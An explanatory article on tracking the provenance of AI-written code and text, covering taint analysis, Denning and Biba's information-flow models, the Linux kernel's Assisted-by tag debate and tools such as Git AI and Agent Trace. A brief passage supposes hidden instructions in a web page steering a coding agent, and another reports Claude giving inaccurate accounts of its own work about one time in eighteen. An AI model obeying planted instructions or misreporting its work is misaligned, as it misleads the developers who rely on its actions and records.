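# Tracking the provenance of AI-generated content through software and documents

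## What it means to track AI-written content

Tracking AI-written content means recording which parts of a program or document a language model wrote, and keeping that record correct as people copy, edit and combine the material. Two methods from computer security do something similar for data. Taint analysis marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through a program. Information-flow control, which is more general, labels each piece of data and enforces rules about where data with that label may go. Researchers developed its theory in the 1970s for classified files, and its use on text from language models is recent.

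The content's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. *PromptMark* (2026), a paper on marking generated code, compares provenance to a chain of custody. AI researchers also use the word for the history of the data that goes into a model, whereas tracking AI-written content concerns the model's output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the provenance of that input data, mostly data used in training.

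### A function and a paragraph

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a customer's orders by name. The assistant reads some project files and a help page on the web, then proposes twelve lines of code. The developer accepts them, lowers the maximum number of results from 100 to 50, and rewrites the line that sorts the orders. She also asks the assistant for a paragraph explaining the function and pastes it into the team's design document. A colleague approves the code, and it goes live.

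A year later the function fails, or an auditor asks about it. A good record would show that a model wrote ten of the lines outright and the developer altered the other two. It would also show which model she used, what the assistant had read beforehand, and who approved the result. The paragraph needs the same kind of record. By then, two people may have shortened it and a third may have copied it into a manual.

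A record is a better way to identify AI-generated code than reading the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided. When told which code was machine-generated, the developers searched and verified more, and their repairs improved. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling generated code even from their own. One wanted a tool that would show which sections were AI-generated and which prompts had produced them.

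The two edited lines are already hard to label as AI or human. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) logs the origin of each changed byte as people work, then computes an AI share for every line. The line with the new limit would be almost entirely AI, and the sorting line almost entirely human. A yes-or-no label would need a cutoff somewhere between those two shares.

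Several kinds of label could hold these facts, a label being any machine-readable statement about origin or trust attached to a piece of content:

- A *commit tag* is a line in the message of a saved code change that declares, among other things, that its author used AI.
- A *line-level record* is stored data on which lines of a file a given AI tool wrote.
- An *attestation* is a signed statement about how someone wrote, reviewed or built a piece of software.
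- A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a holder of the key can detect.

### Taint analysis, step by step

Stripped down, the heart of the developer's function might look like this:

```
name  = web_form("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
run(query)
```

If a visitor types `Smith`, the database returns Smith's orders. But typing `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders.

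To catch this, an analyst first declares `web_form` a *source*, a point where labelled content enters the system. Whatever it returns receives a *taint*, a label marking content as derived from an untrusted source. The taint then spreads by *propagation*, which marks the result of each operation as tainted if any of its inputs is. Line two joins harmless fixed text to `name`, so all of `query` becomes tainted. The call to `run` is a *sink*, a point where using the content could do harm. There the analyser runs a *check*, finds the taint on `query`, and stops the program before anything reaches the database.

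*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, formally defines the procedure. In the worked example, a program reads the number 20, doubles it, adds 5, and tries to jump to the instruction at address 45. Both computed values inherit the input's taint, so the machine halts at the jump. The paper also names the two ways an analysis can go wrong, which are *overtainting* (marking a value that does not derive from a source) and *undertainting* (missing one that does).

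Deciding when to remove a taint is harder than adding it. Combining a number with itself using the "exclusive or" operation always gives zero, but the ordinary rule still taints the result. Similarly, a visitor's input should arguably lose its taint once the program has properly checked it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that without some rule for removal, more and more values become tainted as the program runs, and the taint becomes less informative.

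*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of AI-generated code in real software, proposes treating such code as a taint source in its own right. It argues that most tools treat all code alike once a team has merged it into the shared version. In the running example, the assistant would be the source, the release of the software would be a sink, and the label would have to persist through edits and copies.

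### Levels of trust and how they combine

Ordinary access control determines who may read a piece of data, but not where the data goes next. *Information-Flow Control, A Deep Dive with Keleusma* (2026), a programming tutorial, gives the example of a function that is allowed to read a password and then writes it to a log file. Access rules don't forbid this, but a rule about where the password may flow would.

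Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the mathematics. Her model has a set of security classes and a relation between them, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. An operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

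Denning argued that, on mild assumptions, the classes form a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound, called their *join*. One assumption is that if information may go from A to B and from B to C, it may go from A to C. Otherwise a program could make a forbidden copy from A to C by going through B. As a result, a system needs to check only each individual step, because any sequence of secure steps is also secure.

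Her simplest case has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and nothing confidential may flow into an unconfidential place. Provenance needs the reverse rule, because the concern is where content came from. Kenneth Biba worked out that version in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. An integrity label, or *trust level*, records how far anyone may rely on content, given who or what could have shaped it. With two levels, trusted content may flow anywhere, but untrusted content may flow only into untrusted places, so content that combines the two is untrusted.

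| One part | Other part | Combined content | May enter a trusted place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | trusted | trusted | yes |
| trusted | untrusted | untrusted | no |
| untrusted | trusted | untrusted | no |
| untrusted | untrusted | untrusted | no |

(Biba counts "trusted" as the higher level, so his formulas take the minimum of the two. In Denning's ordering "untrusted" is on top, because everything may flow into it. The results are the same.)

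Denning also distinguished objects whose class is fixed from objects whose class varies with their contents. If the shop gave its release code a fixed "trusted" label, the system would have to refuse the unreviewed function. The design document could instead have a changeable label, which would become "untrusted" when the AI-drafted paragraph was added.

Biba's rules govern programs as well as files, and he offered several versions. Under *strict integrity* a program may read only from its own level or above, and modify only its own level or below. A trusted coding assistant under that rule could never have opened the help page. The *low-water mark* rule lets it read anything but lowers its level to match the least trusted thing it has read:

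new level of program = min(old level of program, level of object read).

After reading the help page, the assistant could no longer change trusted code. MITRE concedes that this "has rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, since a program can lock itself out of files it needs, and only a restart will restore its level. An audit-only variant blocks nothing but records a "corruption level" for each object, which is the lowest level of information that could have gone into modifying it. The corruption level is probably the closest ancestor of a modern provenance record.

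Enforcing any of the blocking rules takes a *reference monitor*, a small trusted component that checks labels and allows or blocks each action. Biba's report requires that every access pass through the monitor, that no unauthorised party alter it, and that its designers be able to prove it follows the policy.

### Influence without copying

Content can affect other content without being copied into it. Denning calls direct transfer an *explicit flow*, as when the visitor's text becomes part of the query. An *implicit flow* works through a decision, as in her example `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at a nonzero value, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. In the running example, a draft paragraph might recommend one database over another. If the developer follows the recommendation but deletes the draft, the draft has still shaped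 the system, even though none of its wording survives.

Implicit flows defeat simple run-time tracking, as a short program that Denning credits to J. S. Fenton demonstrates:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Here b always ends up equal to a. Suppose a is secret and the tracker updates a label only when an assignment runs. If a is true, line two assigns nothing, so c keeps its public label and line three sets b based on a public value. If a is false, c receives the secret label, but line three assigns nothing and b keeps its public label. Either way, b holds the secret value under a public label. A tracker that follows a single run misses this because it doesn't examine the branch not taken. Denning's remedy was to have the compiler analyze the program in advance and insert label updates for assignments that might not happen.

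The strictest goal in this field is *noninterference*, developed by researchers at SRI. It requires that nothing done in one domain can affect what is later observable in another. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the usual test, which runs the program twice, changing only the confidential input, and checks whether an outsider can notice any difference. The version for trust levels changes the untrusted input and requires the trusted output to stay the same. For instance, the shop's list of servers allowed to handle payments should be the same whatever the AI-drafted paragraph contains.

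If noninterference applied to everything, generated code would be useless because it could not affect the product. Systems therefore need *endorsement*, a deliberate, authorised act that raises the trust level of content, such as the colleague's approval of the function. The equivalent for confidentiality is *declassification*. For example, a password checker must reveal at least whether the password matched. In both cases, someone deliberately suspends the guarantee, so the label is afterwards only as reliable as that person's judgement.

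Where endorsements are scarce, the low-trust label spreads until it covers so much that it no longer distinguishes anything, a problem called *label creep*. Sabelfeld and Myers trace the confidentiality version to systems where a program's label can only rise, so once the program has branched on a secret, everything it writes afterwards counts as secret. Biba had found the same problem in a variant of his low-water mark rule that lowered the level of files as well as programs, where careless behaviour could drag every program and file down to the lowest level in the system. In the shop's code, one unreviewed function could taint its file, then every program that includes the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that a marker on nearly every change may also tire reviewers and stop standing out.

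### Labels on files, on values and on what an agent has read

Discussions of "tainted" AI code often run together labels on three different things. The running example contains all of them.

A label on source text records that a model wrote line four of the function. This label belongs to the file and exists whether or not the program runs, whereas the label on `name` belongs to a value and exists only while the program is running. Either label can be present without the other. The visitor's input would be tainted even if the developer had typed the faulty query by hand, and an AI-written function may handle only trusted numbers.

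The help page matters too, because the assistant is an *agent*, a language model that can call tools such as a web browser or a file editor, and what it reads can steer what it does. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) define a source for such systems as any tool whose output may contain content an attacker controls, and a sink as any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect, such as sending an email. If someone had hidden instructions in the help page, everything the assistant did afterwards would be suspect, but its twelve lines would still carry the same "AI-written" label. Systems such as FIDES enforce rules on labels of this kind. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) notes that existing taint tools for web languages look for flows like the one from web form to database. An agent needs a different list of sources, including its stored memories and the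 files in its workspace.

Different fields also use different terms for the same thing, which adds to the confusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" in citation research, "context" in retrieval research, and a "taint source" in security.

### Written, influenced, and any good

*AI-written* describes code or text whose words a model chose. *AI-influenced* describes content that a person or program produced after using AI output, whether or not any AI wording survives. The developer's new sorting line and her choice of database are both AI-influenced but not AI-written. A record of keystrokes can identify AI-written text fairly well but is little help in identifying AI influence. In a project whose members use an assistant daily, nearly everything may soon be AI-influenced in this broad sense.

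Neither term describes quality. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that was probably AI-generated with matched human code. The two were similar in structure, but the AI code had more comments and less reuse across files, and the security differences depended on the programming language. "AI-written" is therefore weak evidence about any particular function. Trust levels have the same limit by design, so a fully trusted developer can still write a bug. Biba defines integrity as a system's adherence to a standard of behaviour, whether or not the standard is a good one. Sabelfeld and Myers add that a system can damage its own integrity without any outside contact, by computing something incorrectly.

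Tracking origin can still help direct scrutiny to where it is thin. *AI Code in the Wild* reports that larger AI-authored changes tend to get more superficial review. A record of influence similarly helps an investigator find the cause of an action, even when the record doesn't justify that action. Wang and colleagues write that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Responsibility is a separate matter, since the developer and her reviewer can be answerable for all twelve lines, whoever wrote them.

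### The trouble with rewording

Taint analysis works on ordinary programs because every operation is known. When a computer joins two strings, the tracker can identify exactly what went into the result. A language model's operations can't be traced this way. According to Cai and colleagues, a model paraphrases, summarises and translates its input, so the exact wording may disappear while the meaning remains. Its decisions, which are equivalent to the `if` statements above, take place inside the network's numerical weights, where no log records them.

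*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls the resulting loss of labels "semantic laundering". In its example, a note about a bug fix in the confidential "Project Titan" becomes a note about a "flagship project", and then just "Improved login security". A tracker that searches for "Project Titan" finds nothing in the last version. Dropping a confidentiality label at that point is defensible because the secret is gone too, but a provenance label should remain because the final phrase still derives from the first note.

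People also reword AI text. When a colleague retypes the AI-drafted paragraph in her own words, an editor that logs keystrokes will record a human author, although the argument and its order may still be the model's. A tracker can apply the join to everything anyone produces after reading AI output, which misses little but invites label creep. Or it can estimate how much of the original survives, though some of these estimates will be wrong. Cai and colleagues include this uncertainty in the label as a confidence score between 0 and 1, whereas the classical taint label was a single bit.

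## Commit tags and other declarations that AI was used

The simplest way to label AI-written code is for its author, or the tool that wrote it, to declare it. Most software projects save their changes, or *commits*, in a program called Git, and commit tags go at the end of a commit's message, each with a name, a colon and a value. When the developer at the online shop commits her function, she could write:

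```
Add customer order lookup

Assisted-by: LLM
```

The tag covers the whole commit, including the ten lines the model wrote, the two she altered, and anything else she saved at the same time, such as a typo she fixed by hand. It can't show whether the model wrote a particular line. But it takes almost no effort to add, it stays in the project's history, and anyone can search thousands of commit messages for it.

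A coding assistant can also add the tag itself if told to. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a Linux kernel contributor, reported that a few lines in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents, were enough. Levin's *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* added a pointer to the kernel's README file to direct AI tools to the kernel's own rules. With either approach, the tag appears only if the model reads the instruction and follows it.

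### The Linux kernel's rules

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers who each look after one part of the code. They discussed a tag for AI tools on their mailing list in July 2025, in the thread *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025). Ryabitsev objected that the information belonged in the *cover letter*, the email that introduces a series of patches, where a developer can explain what the tool did and how much of its output remains.

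The maintainers chose a tag anyway. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin pushed for written rules at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers, and the rules shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. They gave a format and an example:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
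Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are specialised programs for analysing code. Developers did not have to list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers.

The rules also forbade AI agents from adding the much older `Signed-off-by` tag. Whoever adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about the right to submit the code, and only a human can legally do so. The human submitter had to review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. A patch could therefore carry both a tag describing how it was made and a `Signed-off-by` tag identifying the person responsible for it.

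Other projects were stricter. According to It's FOSS, Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and NetBSD, another operating system, classes them as "tainted code" that needs written approval from its core developers. NetBSD's rule resembles the taint analysis described earlier, because AI-generated code gets a low-trust label by default and an endorsement can remove it. Both rules depend on contributors admitting they used AI.

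The kernel's documentation and tools didn't fully support its Assisted-by tag at first. The main guide to submitting patches still didn't mention the new requirement at the end of March, when Corbet (2026) proposed adding a reference to it in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*. The script that checks patches for mistakes expected an email address after this kind of tag, so it reported an error when a developer correctly declared "GitHub Copilot:claude-sonnet-4.6" (Hellström, *checkpatch: teach checkpatch about the Assisted-by: tag for AI-assisted patches*).

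### How the tag shrank and then disappeared

On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM` (Brauner 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*). He complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and asked what anyone gained from knowing the model. He would have preferred to drop disclosure, since most people outside the core group ignored it, but he granted that the short form would still prompt reviewers to take extra care.

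Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Maintainers could find the commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against that model, or if it turned out to be prone to some type of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter. The short tag allows neither use, because a search for "LLM" returns every model's work. Carvalho Chehab quoted another long-standing developer, Theodore Ts'o, who objected to the long form because some contributors use unreleased models whose names aren't public.

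Jeff Layton went further than Brauner and submitted a patch to remove the requirement, arguing that the data was flawed and nobody had said what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, asked him not to remove it. Kroah-Hartman wanted to know when contributors had used a language model, and he already found the tag useful for many patches in his areas.

Two difficulties came up repeatedly, enforcing the tag and deciding how much AI assistance requires it. Vlastimil Babka pointed out that a contributor can deny using AI, and that even a patch with many signs of it offers no definite proof. In a July message to the list, a developer asked what level of help required the tag and offered sample levels, starting with a patch produced from a single prompt. Someone else wondered whether AI code review counted. This matters for the kernel because its developers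 now run several AI models over each patch to review it, as *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes. If review counts as assistance, nearly every patch needs the tag, which is another form of label creep.

Corbet prepared Brauner's patch on 22 July but hesitated to apply it without wider agreement. In the accompanying message, Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping `Assisted-by` tags from patches before accepting them. The permanent history of that part of the kernel could therefore omit AI use that a contributor had disclosed.

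By early September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* called for the short form, `Assisted-by: LLM`, and the kernel's procedure for fixing bugs instructed the AI assistant to add the tag itself. On 8 October, the 2026 Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the requirement. Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. By early November, *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on attribution, though it still barred AI agents from signing off.

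Low compliance was the main reason the Linux kernel stopped requiring developers to disclose AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes made during the development of Linux 7.3, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed at the summit that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. Some had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use partly because they feared a backlash. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought many were ashamed, and worried that a compulsory tag would discourage people from using the tools. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the rule or drop it. At least one participant, Shuah Khan, still found the tag useful.

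Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, much as Ryabitsev had in 2025. A reviewer can then read a short explanation before looking at the code. But the cover letter isn't part of the commit history, so someone tracing a fault a year later would have to find the original email. The Kubernetes project, which makes software for running programs across many servers, has a similar policy. According to another message in the July discussion, it requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line.

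LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will now be able to tell whether a language model introduced a given defect. It also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable in the United States, because applicants for copyright registration are supposed to say which parts of a work AI generated. The first complaint has some force, but nine changes in ten were untagged, so investigators could rarely have relied on the tag. The legal argument goes well beyond the guidance the post quotes, which explains how to fill in an application. The tag also covered a whole commit, so it never identified which parts were AI-generated.

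### Vocabularies for how much AI did

A yes-or-no tag is the same for very different contributions. In October Torvalds posted a series of ten patches. Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The short tag would have been the same for that series as for a comment whose grammar a model had corrected. Ryabitsev's variant, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, lists the tasks the model performed but not how much of each it did.

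*A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), written for the programming language OCaml, grades the human's involvement instead. It borrows four levels from the W3C AI Content Disclosure, a vocabulary for web pages (the W3C is the web's main standards body).

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `none` | no AI involvement |
| `ai-assisted` | a human wrote it and AI edited or refined it |
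| `ai-generated` | AI wrote it, with human prompting and review |
| `autonomous` | AI wrote it without human oversight |

Authors put these labels in the source code, where they can apply to a package, a file or a single function. If the shop used OCaml, the file might look like this:

```
[@@@ai_disclosure "ai-assisted"]
let format_date d = ...
let find_orders name = ...
[@@ai_disclosure "ai-generated"]
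```

The first line covers the whole file, and the last overrides it for `find_orders`. Madhavapeddy chose notes in the source file over commit tags because a person may commit an AI's code, or an agent may commit code that a person has largely rewritten. Developers also often merge several commits into one, which destroys any attribution in the original commits but leaves the notes in the file intact.

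The labels pass down from package to file to function, whereas a join would derive a file's label from the labels of its parts. In the example, a join would make the whole file `ai-generated`, but under the proposal it stays `ai-assisted`. Software that enforced trust levels would therefore need to read every label inside the file and combine them itself.

The scale also combines who wrote the code, which separates `ai-assisted` from `ai-generated`, with whether a person oversaw the work, which separates `ai-generated` from `autonomous`. A provenance record should keep these questions apart. Madhavapeddy also changes the labels as he edits, lowering `ai-generated` to `ai-assisted` after improving the code by hand and deleting the label once he has substantially rewritten it. That is reasonable for showing who now takes responsibility, but a function that a model drafted and a person rewrote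 then looks the same as one that was never labelled, even though it is still AI-influenced.

This is one reason the proposal treats a missing label as "unknown". An author who wants to claim that a piece of code is purely human has to write `none`. Treating a missing label as `none` would have classed 16,649 changes in Linux 7.3 as human work. Airlie's guess was about contributors, but if AI had also helped with 90% of the changes, almost nine in ten of the untagged ones would have involved it. At the summit, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by` tag, which would have been the kernel's equivalent of `none` and just as hard to verify.

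The label "unknown" is hard to act on, though. A cautious system would treat unknown code as untrusted, which in the kernel would put about 90% of recent changes at the lowest trust level. This would be label creep even before any code was combined.

### What declarations miss

Counts of AI-authored commits have a similar problem. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) reports figures for SWE-chat, an existing dataset that links transcripts of AI coding sessions to the commits in 205 real repositories. Of these repositories, 117 (57.1%) had no AI-authored commits, so the median share over a repository's lifetime was zero. The highest share was 55.6%.

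SWE-chat collects projects with logged AI sessions, although 17.6% of them have only one, so even the projects with no AI-authored commits used AI. Their developers may have committed the agent's code as their own or only asked it questions, and the commit data doesn't show which. The figure is also a poor measure of how much code AI wrote, since one commit may change a word and another may add a thousand lines. It doesn't describe software in general either, because few projects log their AI sessions in this way.

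Leith's own dataset sits at the opposite extreme. Extractor is a working tool of 21,000 lines that Claude built over 210 commits, following 678 instructions from a user. No human wrote any of its code, tests or commits. An "AI-written" tag on every commit would be perfectly accurate and would say nothing about which parts deserve scrutiny. The session transcripts are more informative. In 14.3% of the occasions on which Claude generated code, the code contained a real error that the project's tests, also written by Claude, later caught. Claude fixed these errors before committing, so the commit history has no trace of them. (Errors that the tests missed are not in the figure.)

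Leith also checked Claude's answers to the user, using language models to split them into claims and compare those with the software. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when reporting or verifying a fact, 91.1% when explaining how existing code worked, 89.3% when diagnosing the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when proposing a design fix. Because one answer can contain several claims, between a fifth and a quarter of answers contained at least one error. These rates come from a single project with one user, so they may not hold elsewhere.

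Leith's results bear on commit tags because an assistant that writes `Assisted-by: LLM [design, tests]` makes a claim about its own work. Leith didn't test tags, but a tag most resembles a report of fact, the kind of claim Claude got right most often. Even so, an error rate of about one in eighteen is high for a permanent record. A line-level record that the editing software keeps as the code is written doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

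## Recording which lines of code an AI wrote, and keeping the record through edits

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, keeps a line-level record of this kind. Its founder started the project after failing to get the information from the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code. Their dashboards counted the lines the assistants had inserted, and the totals never came close to what GitHub, which hosted the code, showed for the same period. Developers may delete or rewrite inserted lines before committing, so a useful record has to track the lines that remain.

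### From an edit to a note

Git AI relies on *hooks*, commands that a coding agent's software runs automatically at fixed moments, such as before and after each edit. The language model doesn't decide whether to run them, so the record doesn't depend on the model following instructions, which it can fail to do. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe using coding agents at Idaho National Laboratory to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through fusion reactors. In long sessions, the agents failed to follow explicit requirements in the project's AGENTS.md file. For essential records, the team recommends commands that Git itself runs at every commit, outside the agent's control.

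Git AI builds its record in four steps:

1. Just before the agent edits a file, a hook stores a *checkpoint*, a local record of what has changed since the previous checkpoint. Git AI marks those changes as human.
2. The agent writes to the file.
3. A second hook runs immediately afterwards and stores another checkpoint. Git AI marks the new changes as AI-written and records the agent, model and session.
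4. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges and attaches it to the commit as a *Git note*, a piece of text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it.

Suppose the online shop's order function occupies lines 40 to 51 of `orders.py`. The developer lowered the limit on line 45 and rewrote the sorting on line 47 before committing. The note would look roughly like this:

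```
shop/orders.py
  session_1 40-44,46,48-51
---
{"schema_version": "authorship/3.0.0", ...}
```

Below the dashes, Git AI stores each session's agent, model and human author, along with a link to the full conversation. Later releases also link each line to the tool call that produced it, which helps when a session has run for hours.

Both edited lines are missing from the AI ranges because Git AI attributes each line to whoever last edited it, human or AI, according to its *Compatibility and Limitations*. The line where the developer only changed 100 to 50 therefore counts as hers, although the byte-by-byte method described earlier would attribute almost all of it to the AI.

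To find a line's origin later, Git AI starts with `git blame`, a standard command that lists the commit that last changed each line and the line's number in that commit. It then checks whether that number falls in an AI range in the commit's note. The note remains correct even when the file grows. If someone adds 30 lines above the function, the function starts at line 70, but blame still traces its first line to line 40 of the original commit.

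### Agent Trace, a shared format

Git AI supports agents from several companies but is now part of one of them, OpenAI, according to the banner on its *Track AI Code all the way to production*. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that the founders had joined the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Git AI's command-line tool is still free and open source. Its notes are plain text in the user's own repository, and docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, hosts another tool's code for reading them, so a team that stopped using Git AI could keep the labels it already had.

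A format that no single tool defines would make this easier. The company behind the Cursor editor proposed one in January, in Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026). A record for the order function might be:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "...",
  "timestamp": "2026-02-03T10:15:00Z",
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "..."},
  "files": [{
    "path": "shop/orders.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "provider/model-name"},
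      "ranges": [
        {"start_line": 40, "end_line": 44, "content_hash": "murmur3:5c0e71d2"},
        {"start_line": 46, "end_line": 46},
        {"start_line": 48, "end_line": 51}
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `vcs` field identifies the version-control system and the revision, which for Git is the commit. Each conversation can also have a link to its transcript. The contributor has one of four types:

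| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `human` | a human developer wrote the code directly |
| `ai` | AI generated it |
| `mixed` | a human edited AI output, or AI edited human code |
| `unknown` | nobody can determine the origin |

The label `mixed` describes the developer's two edited lines more accurately than Git AI's all-or-nothing rule does, but it can't show how much of each line she wrote.

Agent Trace looks up a line in much the same way as Git AI. A tool uses blame to find the revision that last touched line N, looks up the record for that revision and file, and finds the range containing line N. Taken literally, the last step gives wrong answers in a file that has grown, because N is the line's current number and the ranges use line numbers from the earlier revision. An implementation has to use the line's number in that revision, as Git AI does.

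The optional *content hash* is a short code computed from the text of a range, which lets a tool recognise the same text after it moves within a file or to another one. Changing even one character in the range changes the hash, so the tool can no longer use it to recognise the text. Cursor doesn't specify whether a tool should ignore spacing when computing the hash. A tool can also confuse very short ranges, since a line containing only a closing bracket has the same hash wherever it appears. The hashes in the specification's examples are 32 bits long, so among about 77,000 different ranges there is an even chance that at least two share a hash.

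Cursor's specification leaves the hardest questions open. It doesn't define where tools should store records or how they should handle rebases and merges, which rearrange a project's history. Cursor expects implementations to try different approaches to rebases and merges, and may adopt something from them later. The specification's `vcs` field is optional, and the "minimal valid" record in the appendix omits it, so that record has no revision and the blame lookup can't find it. The formal schema also requires a two-part version number such as 1.0, which rules out the 0.1.0 in the specification's own examples.

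By late 2026 Agent Trace was still at version 0.1.0 and marked as a request for comments (RFC). The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put it in the "Assess" category of its April technology review and saw early signs of adoption, with support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode. Thoughtworks also listed Git AI as an implementation of Agent Trace. con/serve's *git ai*, a guide for research software projects, describes Git AI's approach only as aligned with Agent Trace and suggests that the two may converge on a common format. The guide lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the specification's backers.

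### Why ordinary Git operations break the labels

Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents, its message and the identifier of the commit before it. If a developer changes an old commit, it gets a new identifier, and so does every commit built on it. Git attaches notes to a commit's identifier, so the notes stay with the old commits when developers switch to the new ones.

Developers often rewrite or copy commits. A *rebase* takes the commits on a branch, a separate line of work, and recreates them on top of a newer version of the project. A *squash* combines several commits into one. A *cherry-pick* copies a single commit to another branch, and an *amend* replaces the latest commit with a corrected one. Even if the code is identical afterwards, the resulting commits are new and have no notes.

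Cursor points out that Jujutsu, another version-control system, gives each change an identifier that survives rebasing and amending. A tool could use that identifier to find the record afterward, but amending the change may make the recorded line numbers wrong.

Git AI deals with this by rewriting the notes after each operation. After a rebase, according to Git AI, the tool takes the labels from the tip of the old branch and goes through the new commits in order, writing a new note for the AI-written passages that first appear in each one. It tries to match passages to their original session even if the developer reordered, split or adjusted them while resolving a conflict. If the developer dropped a commit during the rebase, its labels disappear too.

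A `git reset` can undo a commit while leaving its changes in the developer's files, so Git AI copies the labels from the note back into checkpoints, ready for the next commit. According to Git AI, the rewritten notes usually appear 5 to 100 milliseconds after an operation finishes, so a program that reads the new commit sooner may find no labels on it.

### The order function, moved and squashed

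A week after committing the function, the developer moves it to a new file, `search.py`. She cuts it from `orders.py`, pastes it below two lines of imports, and commits. By default, blame credits all twelve lines to this second commit. No agent took part in that commit, so a tool that only looked up its record would find no AI ranges and would count the ten AI-written lines as human-written.

Content hashes could recover most of the labels here, because the text of lines 40–44 and 48–51 hasn't changed. Git AI's developers announced in version 1.0 that the tool keeps labels when code is copied and pasted within a project. However, according to the tool's *Changelog*, they removed copy detection from one of its comparisons because it left parts of some commits with no attribution data. They also acknowledge that renaming an entire file with `git mv` is a gap in the tool's tracking. The labels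 may therefore survive when the developer cuts and pastes the function but not when she renames the file.

She then fixes a typo in a third commit, and the team squashes all three into one before adding the work to the main branch. The squashed commit starts with no note, and the old notes belong to commits that are no longer in the branch's history. Git AI merges the labels and should write:

```
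shop/search.py
  session_1 3-7,9,11-14
```

These are the same ten lines in their new positions. `orders.py` isn't in the note because the finished change adds no lines to that file. `git blame` now attributes the whole function to the squashed commit, but the note still identifies the session that produced the ten lines.

Often a colleague squashes the commits by pressing a button on the hosting site. The squash then happens on a server, where the developer's copy of Git AI isn't running. Git AI offers scripts for a team's automated build system that can transfer the labels, but the team has to add the scripts to each repository it wants to monitor.

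### Where the record goes wrong

Git AI's changelog lists bugs in which squash merges, rebases and forks (separate copies of a repository) dropped notes or assigned them wrongly, although its developers wrote in the 1.0 announcement that it could reliably track AI code through any Git workflow. Resolving a conflict during a rebase could delete labels, and a rebase could write them onto unrelated commits. In one bug, a single out-of-date checkpoint prevented Git AI from writing any note for an entire commit. After some teams lost labels under heavy load, the developers rewrote the replay code from scratch and added a *fuzzer*, a program that tests it with random sequences of Git operations.

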